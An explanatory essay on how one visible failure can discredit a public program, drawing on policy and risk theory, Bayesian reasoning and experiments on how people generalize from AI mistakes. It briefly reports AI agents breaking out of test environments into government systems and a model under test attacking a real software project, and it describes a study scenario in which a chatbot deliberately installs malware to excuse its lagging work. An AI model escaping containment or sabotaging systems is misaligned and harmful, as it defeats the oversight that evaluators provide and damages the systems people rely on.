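# How one visible failure can discredit a public technology program

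## What it means for one failure to discredit a program

Governments do much of their work through continuing programs of lending, funding, research or testing, each made up of many separate projects. Some projects fail, and usually few outsiders notice. Sometimes, though, a failure reaches the news, is easy to describe, and comes with a name, a place or a victim. A familiar claim in politics is that one such salient failure can discredit a whole program, which then loses support, money or permission to operate even where its other projects are sound.

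People who claim that one failure can discredit a program usually cite three cases. Solyndra, a California solar panel maker, went bankrupt in September 2011 after taking a federally guaranteed loan, and its name became shorthand for public money wasted on clean energy. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999, and many histories of the field date the start of a lean decade to his death. Reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and within months Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power.

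The state had played a different role in each case. The US Department of Energy chose Solyndra from a pool of applicants for a loan guarantee, a government promise to repay a lender if the borrower defaults. The bankruptcy therefore cost taxpayers money and made the department's choice look bad. In gene therapy, public money paid for much of the research and federal agencies oversaw the trials. When Gelsinger died, people complained that those in charge had failed to protect a volunteer, and few complained of a lost investment. At Fukushima, a private utility owned and ran the plant, while the Japanese government had promoted nuclear power for decades and also licensed and inspected the reactors.

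These are different accusations, and the word "program" describes some of the cases better than others. Congress can close a loan program with one vote, but nobody could close "nuclear power" after Fukushima because it rested on dozens of national policies, most of them in countries with no responsibility for the plant. Treating the three cases as one pattern therefore means assuming that voters, legislators and regulators react alike to a bad loan, a death in a hospital and an accident abroad, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

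### Four things that can fall

After a failure, a program can lose at least four separate things, each held by different people, so "support" is too coarse a word for the loss.

Public opinion is what people tell pollsters about the program or the technology. It can drop sharply and recover within months. If only one party's voters turn against a program, the national average may fall only a little, even though the program has lost its chance of winning votes from both parties.

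Political support is the willingness of legislators and ministers to vote for a program, defend it in public and spend time on it. Politicians often act on what they expect opponents to say at the next election, so they may withdraw support before public opinion changes. A politician's attack on the program can also change public opinion.

Money includes budgets, lending authority, and the private investment that accompanies them. A program can keep spending for years after losing its supporters in the legislature, and it can lose funds in general budget cuts unrelated to the failure.

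Officials' willingness to take risks is the hardest of the four to see, because no vote or poll records it. After a scandal, a loan officer may approve only the safest borrowers, and a reviewer may ask for one more study. The signs are indirect, such as slower approvals, stricter conditions and unused lending authority. A program can keep its whole budget and still stop serving its purpose. If it was meant to back technologies that banks consider too risky, but officials now back only what a bank would accept, it does very little that would not have happened without it.

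The four need not change together, or even in the same direction. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems had damaged trust in AI. It also calls for a stronger public role in testing AI, including a way to address the lack of statutory powers for access to models. This is one committee's view, but it suggests that a failure can reduce trust in a technology while increasing political support for the people who check it.

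The statement "the failure discredited the program" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which of the four fell, how far, and for how long.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if a fall is real and has been measured, the failure may not have caused it. The effect of a failure is the difference between what happened to the program and what would have happened without the failure (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so people tend to compare the program before and after the failure and treat the difference as the effect.

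Comparing support before and after a failure can overstate the failure's effect. Suppose 60 percent of the public supports a program on the day of the failure and 50 percent supports it two years later. By that comparison, the failure lowered support by ten points. But if support had already been falling by three points a year and had continued at that rate, it would have reached 54 percent without the failure, so the failure accounts for only four of the ten points.

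A decline that follows a failure may have another cause. The field may already have been shrinking, or the program may have had a fixed end date. The law behind Solyndra's guarantee set a deadline of September 30, 2011 for new guarantees of that kind, and the company filed for bankruptcy earlier that month. An observer who saw the lending stop that autumn without knowing about the deadline would have wrongly blamed the bankruptcy. A recession, an election, or a drop in the price of a competing product around the same time could also explain a decline.

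People can also underestimate a failure's effect. If a field's funding would have grown by 10 percent a year but grows by only 2 percent after a failure, the failure may have cost the field a lot of money even though funding never fell. A failure can also bring forward a decision that would have been made anyway, in which case its effect is large for a year or two but close to nothing over twenty years.

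Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the failure by extending the earlier trend, comparing the program with similar ones that had no failure, or comparing countries that reacted with countries that did not. All of these methods rely on assumptions. A trend can change for reasons unrelated to the failure. And if a failure also damages similar programs, using them for comparison will make the damage look smaller than it was.

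### Cases picked for their endings

Solyndra, Gelsinger and Fukushima cannot show how often a highly visible failure leads to collapse, however well the three cases are documented. Writers remember them because support fell, or seemed to fall, afterward. Choosing cases this way leaves out the failures after which support held, which would be evidence against the claim.

The table below uses invented numbers for 200 programs over ten years.

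| | Support collapsed | Support held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a salient failure | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Had no salient failure | 15 | 85 | 100 |

In this imaginary world, a salient failure slightly raises the chance of collapse, from 15 percent to 20 percent. But a historian who starts with the 35 collapsed programs and looks for failures will find that 20 of them, more than half, had one, and could argue persuasively that a single disaster ruined each of the 20. Those accounts would leave out the 80 programs that had a disaster and carried on, as well as the 15 that ended quietly for other reasons. Without those 15, nobody can tell whether a collapse rate of 20 percent is high.

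When a program ends, journalists and politicians look for the moment it went wrong and retell that moment for years, while a comparable failure in a program that survived is forgotten. A list of well-known failures therefore overrepresents programs that collapsed. Researchers can avoid this bias by first listing failures according to a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every default above a certain size or every death in a certain class of trial, and only then looking up what became of each program.

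A single well-documented case can still show that one failure can discredit a program, though not how often this happens. It can also show the steps, including who withdrew first, what argument they gave, and which of the four losses came first.

### When a program deserves the blame

Saying that a failure discredited a program tends to obscure whether the loss of support was a mistake. That depends on why the project failed.

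An isolated failure has a cause confined to one project. If a bridge collapses because its contractor poured bad concrete, other bridges are as sound as they were before. A common-cause failure comes from something that other projects share. If the bridge collapses because of an error in the highway department's design manual, every bridge built from that manual has the same weakness. The two collapses look the same on the news, but closing the other bridges would be wasteful in the first case and necessary in the second.

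It is usually hard to tell whether a failure discredits a whole program, partly because the answer depends on whether one looks at the failed project or at the practices behind it. Solyndra's trouble may have been peculiar to its own product, but how carefully the Energy Department checked its borrowers matters for every loan. A patient's fatal reaction may be specific to one treatment at one dose, while the researchers' habits in reporting side effects may extend to many trials. A seawall that is too low affects one stretch of coast, but a regulator that accepted the operator's assurances about that wall may have accepted similar assurances elsewhere.

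Investigators need months or years to find the cause of a failure, but politicians have to respond within days. Pausing the whole program while the cause is unknown can be reasonable, because a pause does little harm if the failure turns out to be isolated and may save lives if it doesn't. Such a pause does not yet mean the program is discredited. That term fits better when the loss of support outlasts the inquiry, which is troubling if investigators have traced the fault to a single project and the program still never regains its support. The opposite mistake, which gets less attention, is for a program to keep its support after a common-cause failure because its defenders persuaded everyone that the fault was isolated.

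### Public evaluators of AI

The same questions now apply to public AI evaluators, a young kind of program. These government-funded bodies run structured tests of what AI models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), an early policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes plans to test whether models could help people carry out attacks, how they affect society, whether their safeguards withstand determined users, and whether they might escape human control. It also states that the new institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and that its tests might miss the full extent of a model's abilities.

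That institute is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It opened in November 2023, succeeding a taskforce that had operated since April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" on February 14, 2025, and told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI had a serious incident of its own in July 2026, when a model under test attacked a real software project.

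The American counterpart is on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group ARI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that was still recent in late October 2026, when Madison Alder mentioned it in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to its official page, NIST's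 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model. AISI has no legal power to do so and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The goodwill of a foreign government matters too. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, then withdrew the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. An evaluator in this position could lose most of its work even if its budget and public opinion stayed the same.

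British ministers have sent mixed signals about changing this. On October 12 they promised to examine stronger legal protections, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Days later the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan. But in December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*.

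In May, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued that the US administration had no authority to mandate vetting of frontier models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for early access to models with advanced hacking ability. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order's text rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than CAISSI, decides which models the order covers (Mingyan Liu, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, dispute that any of this is still voluntary, because in June the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. Even on their account, the administration used export rules to do this, and CAISSI's own agreements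 with developers remain voluntary.

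## Theories of why one event can outweigh a whole record

A program that depends on goodwill can lose it after one bad week, and programs backed by a statute and a budget sometimes fare no better. Since the 1980s, social scientists have explained this in three main ways. Political scientists who study how issues reach governments look at the attention a disaster brings and the people who use that attention. Risk researchers study what the public takes an accident to mean. Others focus on officials' fear of blame. Most of these scholars were writing about disasters, hazards and unpopular policies, so applying their ideas to loan or research programs takes some care.

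### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about why Congress takes up some issues and ignores others. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. Change becomes possible when an advocate joins all three during a brief "window of opportunity." Bad statistics may not be enough to open the window, and problems often need "a little push" (quoted in Birkland 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). The push can be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

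Kingdon thought an event has little effect by itself unless it fits a worry people already have or happens close in time to other events. The transportation specialists he interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, when a DC-10 crashed in Chicago months after a midair collision over San Diego. Road travel is more dangerous than flying, but road accidents kill a few people at a time in scattered places.

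Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, narrowed the idea of a focusing event to something researchers could measure. The event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must fall on a definable place or community. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have no head start in preparing their account. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get, and looked for their effects over the following two years.

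On Birkland's account, news coverage after a focusing event is mostly negative. Groups that already wanted a change present the event as proof that existing policy failed and offer a remedy they had ready. They try to expand the issue by drawing in more people and asking larger questions, while groups that prefer the status quo try to contain it. Both sides know that attention will fade, so reformers push for quick action while defenders try to delay it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents in the study changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but that the groups' behavior varied greatly with the type of event and how the field was organized.

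Two accidents led to different responses in Congress. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified before Congress more often than before and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less and talked about spills in general. The public could see oiled birds on a wild coast, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock over cleanup law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 left no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody. The nuclear industry was therefore quite willing to testify, and it presented the accident as a success for the plant's backup systems. The two sides in the nuclear debate were already far apart, and the accident produced fewer concrete results in Congress.

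If Birkland is right, the damage to a public program depends less on the size of the failure than on whether organized opponents have an alternative ready. A failure in a program that nobody was campaigning against should bring some bad news coverage and little else. Attention also does not always hurt a program. Congress responded to the Exxon Valdez spill by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which gave the government more responsibilities.

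Birkland's early work implied, and a 2006 book stated, that an event exposes a policy failure and so prompts officials to learn from it. By 2019 Birkland was calling that view incomplete at best. An event can draw attention without adding information, since specialists in fields where disasters are common usually already know how things go wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act before any commission had investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission of inquiry began work more than a year after the attacks. Hijackers had carried weapons through checkpoints and forced their way into cockpits, yet the debate over aviation security spread far beyond screening and cockpit doors, mostly to proposals that specialists had discussed before.

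After September 11, Congress moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into a new department. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that the attacks gave little reason for the move, because emergency crews had responded reasonably well, and that the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

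DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, add in *During Disaster* (2021) that many disasters fail to set off any serious mobilization, and that single events tend not to open policy windows. Instead, experience builds up over several events. They also warn against treating a new law as a sign of learning, since many such laws only send more money to existing institutions. Politicians' claims that a failure taught them a program was unsound therefore deserve suspicion, particularly if they were saying the same thing a year earlier, though they may have been right then.

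### The accident as a signal

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some accidents alarm the public and seriously affect society even though experts rate them as minor, while people pay little attention to indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt. Experts usually measure a risk by multiplying the chance of an event by the harm it would do, and that product explains neither reaction. The paper draws instead on communications theory, in which each transmitter along a line strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and sends on a new version.

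Information about an accident passes through "stations" such as scientists, agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. A large volume of information can strengthen the message, as can open disagreement among experts, dramatic reporting, and the images that particular words call up, as "dump" does for a waste site. People interpret the message using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from the groups they belong to, and they consider what the event might mean for the future. Sometimes they start to avoid a place or a technology altogether, which Kasperson and colleagues call stigma. These reactions cause further harm, which can set off another round of alarm. The effects spread from the victims to the company or agency, then to the rest of the industry, and occasionally to unrelated technologies.

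Spillover is the transfer of a judgment about one case to others of its kind. In one clear example, Switzerland recalled its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered 200 tons incinerated. French makers were pleased at first to see a rival in trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25 percent.

Kasperson and colleagues took the idea of a signal from earlier research on risk perception, particularly *Perception of risk* (1987), a *Science* article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, one of their coauthors. A train wreck can kill many people and change very little, because the public understands how trains crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or in a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more alarm if people conclude that those in charge do not understand the technology or cannot control it. People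 then expect more accidents, perhaps worse ones. Some signals involve no accident. People may decide that managers are hiding something when a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience. When officials compare a contaminant with bigger dangers to reassure the public, people may conclude that the officials do not care who gets hurt.

This means that a public program's unfamiliarity matters more than the size of the loss. A given failure should do much more harm to a new kind of program, run by people whose competence the public has had no chance to judge, than to an old one.

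The framework is easier to apply after an event than before one. The paper that introduced it called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks provoke a strong reaction. A later analysis of 128 hazard events, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, gives it some support. The analysis found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts and varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk.

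The word "amplification" also causes trouble because it suggests that there is a correct level of concern and the public has exceeded it. Kasperson and colleagues reject this reading and deny that there is a "true" risk that the public distorts. But the framework still compares public reactions with expert opinion. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012), for example, starts from events that experts consider relatively minor. If there is no correct level of concern, the framework can describe how a program lost its standing, but it cannot show whether that loss was justified.

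### Officials who expect blame

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Political scientists call this tendency negativity bias. For a minister with 29 sound projects and one failure in the headlines, the sound projects will win few votes and the failure could lose many. The minister therefore has no reason to weigh the whole record, even knowing that it is good.

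Weaver writes that politicians can avoid blame by keeping the matter off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck, or changing sides and joining the critics. They may also give up their own discretion, even where it could have earned them credit. A lending program, for example, could replace officials' judgment with a rigid formula so that nobody has to answer for choosing a bad borrower.

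In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts strategies for avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies include winning the argument, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. Agency strategies are about who formally holds responsibility. For example, a minister who hands decisions to a separate body can blame that body. Policy strategies are choices about how to work, such as avoiding any activity that could go visibly wrong. Hood does not think blame is all bad, since it can help establish who was responsible. A scandal can do some good, for instance, by forcing an agency to admit that its reviewers were careless.

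Negativity bias would explain why politicians may abandon a program before public opinion has moved. It also gives officials a strong reason to hide a failure, and if they succeed, that failure won't discredit the program.

Some evidence suggests that politicians misjudge their own interests when they avoid blame. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. Voters also do not always punish losses more than they reward gains. In research on welfare reform, governments gained about as much support for expansions as they lost for cutbacks. Both findings suggest that a minister who stood by a program might lose less support than he or she expects, but neither refutes Weaver, whose argument requires only that politicians fear blame.

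### Where the accounts disagree

When a government loan goes bad, Slovic's idea implies that the public should take it calmly, because people already know that some borrowers default and the event carries little signal. Birkland's account still implies a fight if an opposition party has been attacking the program for a year. Under Weaver's account, a minister who announced the loan in person has a reason to drop the program even if the polls have not moved.

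In a new and little-understood field with no organized opponents, a small accident could alarm the public without leading to a campaign in the legislature, because no group would have a remedy ready to propose.

The accounts also differ on Three Mile Island. Kasperson and colleagues present the accident as an example of ripple effects, which included stricter regulation, more public opposition and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. They add that operators stopped and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who say that the old alliance of officials and legislators that promoted nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974, before the accident, and that new civilian plants had practically no future. The accident probably hurt an industry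 that was already in decline, but anyone who traces its effects outward will tend to include losses that were coming anyway.

These theories disagree about what changes when a program falls. Birkland points to attention and the balance of political forces, and Weaver to the incentives of politicians, who need not believe anything new about the program. Only the idea of a signal is about belief, so people who act on a signal can be right or wrong about what it means.

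### When a large change of mind is rational

Suppose a program makes 30 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and suppose the defaults are independent. The chance that all 30 borrowers repay is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is about 4 percent. The chance of at least one default is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Here p is the chance that any one loan defaults and n is the number of loans. Such a program is nearly certain to produce a bad loan, and on average it will produce three. Even with a 2 percent chance of default on each loan, the chance of at least one among 30 is about 45 percent. A critic who says that a well-run program would never have had a default is asking for something that hardly any lender could deliver. (The figures are invented and are not the loss rates of the program that lent to Solyndra.)

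In practice nobody knows the true default rate, and people revise their estimate as they learn more. Statisticians can represent an uncertain starting estimate with a Beta distribution, here Beta(1, 9). It spreads belief over many possible default rates, with a mean of 10 percent, as if the observer had already seen one default and nine repayments. Each new default adds one to the first number, and each repayment adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

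Suppose two observers of a loan program start with the same belief about its default rate, Beta(1, 9), which gives an expected rate of 10 percent. The first sees the record of all 30 loans, with one default and 29 repayments. That observer's belief becomes Beta(2, 38), and the expected rate falls to 2/40, or 5 percent. The second hears only about the default, so the belief becomes Beta(2, 9) and the expected rate rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. Both updated correctly on the information they had, but their estimates moved in opposite directions because the second observer never heard about the repayments.

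The second observer wrongly treats the reported loan as if it had been picked at random, when journalists reported it because it defaulted. An observer who knows that there were 30 loans, and that the press would have reported a default on any of them, has learned only that at least one of the 30 defaulted. That would probably have happened in most programs of this size, good or mediocre, so the estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. The volume of coverage, which Kasperson and colleagues list as an amplifier, can make the error much worse. Someone who hears ten stories about the same default, and half-consciously counts each as a new one, arrives at Beta(11, 9), which has an expected default rate of 55 percent. Experiments would be needed to show whether people reason this way.

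The effect of one event also depends on how much experience is behind the starting belief. Beta(10, 90) also has a mean of 10 percent, but it reflects 100 earlier loans instead of ten, so one reported default moves the mean only to 11/101, or about 11 percent. This may partly explain why a train wreck changes so few minds. The public has a long record of trains to set against the wreck but no such record for a new technology, so some extra alarm over an unfamiliar system is reasonable.

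### Failures that share a cause

All of this assumes that the loans fail independently and that only the failure rate matters. Failures with a common cause need a different calculation. An observer might think there is a 10 percent chance that the program's checks are broken, so that reviewers are approving projects they should reject. A given project fails with probability 0.8 if the checks are broken and 0.1 if they work. The observer then sees one project fail.

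The failure could have happened in two ways. The probability that the checks are broken and the project fails is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The probability that the checks work and the project still fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Given the failure, the chance that the checks are broken is therefore 0.08 divided by 0.17, or about 47 percent. One event has moved the observer from mild doubt to almost even odds, without any bias or panic. The observer should now put the chance that the next project fails at about 43 percent, up from 17 percent.

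The observer's estimate jumps because 0.8 is eight times 0.1. If broken checks raised the chance of failure only to 0.3, the same event would move the estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent. This ratio is one way to interpret Slovic's notion of a signal. An accident is a strong signal when it would be much more likely under bad management than under good management, and a weak one when it would be about equally likely under either. By the same reasoning, a minister's decision to abandon a program is poor evidence that the program was bad if, as Weaver suggests, the minister would have abandoned a good one just as fast.

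A good record can still restore the program's credibility. If a second project has come through a real test, the chance that the checks are broken drops from 47 percent to about 16 percent, and it drops to 4 percent if a third project has too. Projects that have not been tested add little or nothing. A loan's first year does not show much about whether the borrower will repay, and a seawall that has never faced a large wave is no evidence that it could withstand one. Projects that passed under older, stricter checks do not count either. A program's defenders often cite dozens of projects without trouble when hardly any of them have yet had a chance to fail.

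The observer at 47 percent does not yet know why the project failed, and the cause will determine whether losing confidence in the whole program was an error or a sound inference. If an inquiry finds a cause that no check could have caught, and that was equally likely whether or not the checks worked, the failure is no evidence about the checks and the estimate should go back to 10 percent. If the inquiry finds that reviewers skipped the same step on every file, 47 percent was too low.

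## Experiments on how people generalize from one failure

Most people who learn of a failure have only a headline, not the exact probabilities that the observer used to go from 10 percent to 47 percent after one failure. Psychologists have tested how much people's judgment changes in that situation, and whether they change their minds only about the thing that failed or also about others of its kind. Most of these experiments are short surveys in which some people read about a failure and others read a slightly different story. Much of the recent work compares mistakes by machines with mistakes by people, so researchers know more about reactions to a faulty algorithm than to a bad loan.

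### Good news and bad news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that some features of modern societies systematically destroy trust. Part of the evidence was a survey that asked people whether each of 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers, and by how much. Bad events had a much greater effect than good ones, which Slovic attributed to an "asymmetry principle" that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

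Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the archived description of the data, states that people rated each event as though it were the only one. The survey therefore could not show how people weigh a bad event against a long good record, as they would for most public programs. Some of the asymmetry may also be sound reasoning, since even badly run plants can go years without an accident.

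Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tested another explanation, that people give more weight to news that agrees with what they already believe. They surveyed 396 people about genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion already leaned against it, and again found that bad events had more impact on trust than good ones. Most of the pattern fitted that explanation. Supporters and opponents each interpreted events in line with their existing beliefs, and only people with intermediate attitudes still gave bad news more weight. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, likewise found that both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference.

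If people react to public programs in the same way, a visible failure would confirm the views of a program's opponents, have little effect on its firm supporters, and turn some undecided people against it. A young program that few people have an opinion about would be the most vulnerable.

### From one agency's mistake to another's

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) asked in *Algorithmic Transference* whether people who learn of a mistake at one public agency expect a different agency to make it too. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people in total, and preregistered their methods for all of them before collecting the data.

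In one study, people read a story adapted from real news about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would get such calculations wrong. The table gives the average ratings from this study and five similar ones. The last column is Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

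| Failure in the story | People | Next algorithm will fail | Next person will fail | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits miscalculated | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Welfare payments miscalculated | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits miscalculated | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Consumer complaints mishandled | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
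| Errors in police monitoring of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

A d of 0.35 is fairly small. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between the groups. With a d of 0.99, that would happen about 76 percent of the time.

Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In the unemployment study, participants rated the algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another than the human staff were (5.60 against 4.46), and this perception statistically accounted for the gap. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not predict who generalized more. The gap also appeared in the fraud study, where all the participants had a background in technology.

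However, everyone in these studies read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, the ratings cannot show how much the failure itself lowered people's expectations. The paper's subtitle describes the reaction as overgeneralizing, which is fair only if the systems differ. Longoni and colleagues argue that they usually do, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own systems. But if Arkansas and Kentucky had bought the same software, people would have been right to expect the same errors.

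The ratings for human error matter more for a program run by people, and they are only a little above the midpoint of the scale. In a separate 299-person study, participants generalized from one company's mistake to another company about as much as from one person's mistake to another person (4.21 and 4.46, a difference within chance). They generalized more from an algorithm's mistake (5.14). These results give no reason to expect an unusually large spillover from a bad loan.

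Two of the studies involved something like a public watchdog. In one, people read that an audit had found that either an algorithm or an employee at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had mishandled most complaints. Those who read about an algorithm were less willing to take a complaint to their own state's consumer agency if it also used one (4.36 against 3.56, where 7 meant that they definitely would not). In the police study, people's trust in a second police department was 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. That gap (d = 1.13) is larger than any in the table, but the expectation of another failure accounted for only about a quarter of it. Many people may dislike having an algorithm monitor child abuse whether or not one has failed.

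### From one AI to all AIs

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied wrongdoing instead of error and included a comparison group. People read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the comparison version, the assistant followed standard procedure. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

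In the first experiment, with 720 people, the chatbot's misdeed raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. The human assistant's misdeed raised the rating for human personal assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The AI's misdeed raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, about two-fifths of the change in Ezal's own rating. The human's misdeed barely changed the rating for humans in general (4.05 without it, 4.15 with it).

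Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as one uniform group and lack stable expectations about them. This double standard may not be unreasonable, since most people have far more experience of other people than of AI. The first experiment is probably the better guide to public programs, because "personal assistant" is an occupation, like "loan officer", and in that experiment one human assistant's misconduct did count against the others.

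The researchers used a single scenario and did not follow up to see whether the effect lasted. They also excluded 139 of the 866 people they recruited for the first experiment and 182 of 866 for the second, for giving incomplete answers or failing attention and comprehension checks.

Later work supports the basic finding about AI. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and found that people generalized AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing AIs as alike. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

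According to a study abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people conclude too much from an AI's failure at a task humans find easy, because they assume the same tasks are easy or hard for both. A silly mistake may therefore damage confidence more than a serious error on a difficult problem, even when it is weaker evidence of overall quality.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

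In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a system after watching it fail. In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. Some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. Others made the predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Four further studies, with 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 people, changed the task, the payment rule or the person whose predictions were the alternative to the model's.

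The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's on the student task, and 90 to 97 percent more when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In the four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were still less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had watched both forecasters, although 83 percent of them had seen the model do better. In the largest study, some people expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. Of these, 55 percent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

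Some of the lost confidence corrected an earlier overestimate. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions guessed that the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. People who had watched the model guessed about 15. Experience also halved their guesses about their own accuracy, from about 17 states to about 8, when the true figure was 2. On this measure, their confidence in the model fell proportionally no more than their confidence in themselves. Betting on themselves was still a mistake, because the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 on the student task, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

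People who watched both forecasters saw the successes and failures of each, much like a program's full record, but they still lost confidence in the model. People seem to have learned more from the model's errors than from the human forecasters' larger errors. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one. Likewise, a program's good record may do little to maintain confidence in it if people judge its mistakes more strictly than those of the alternative.

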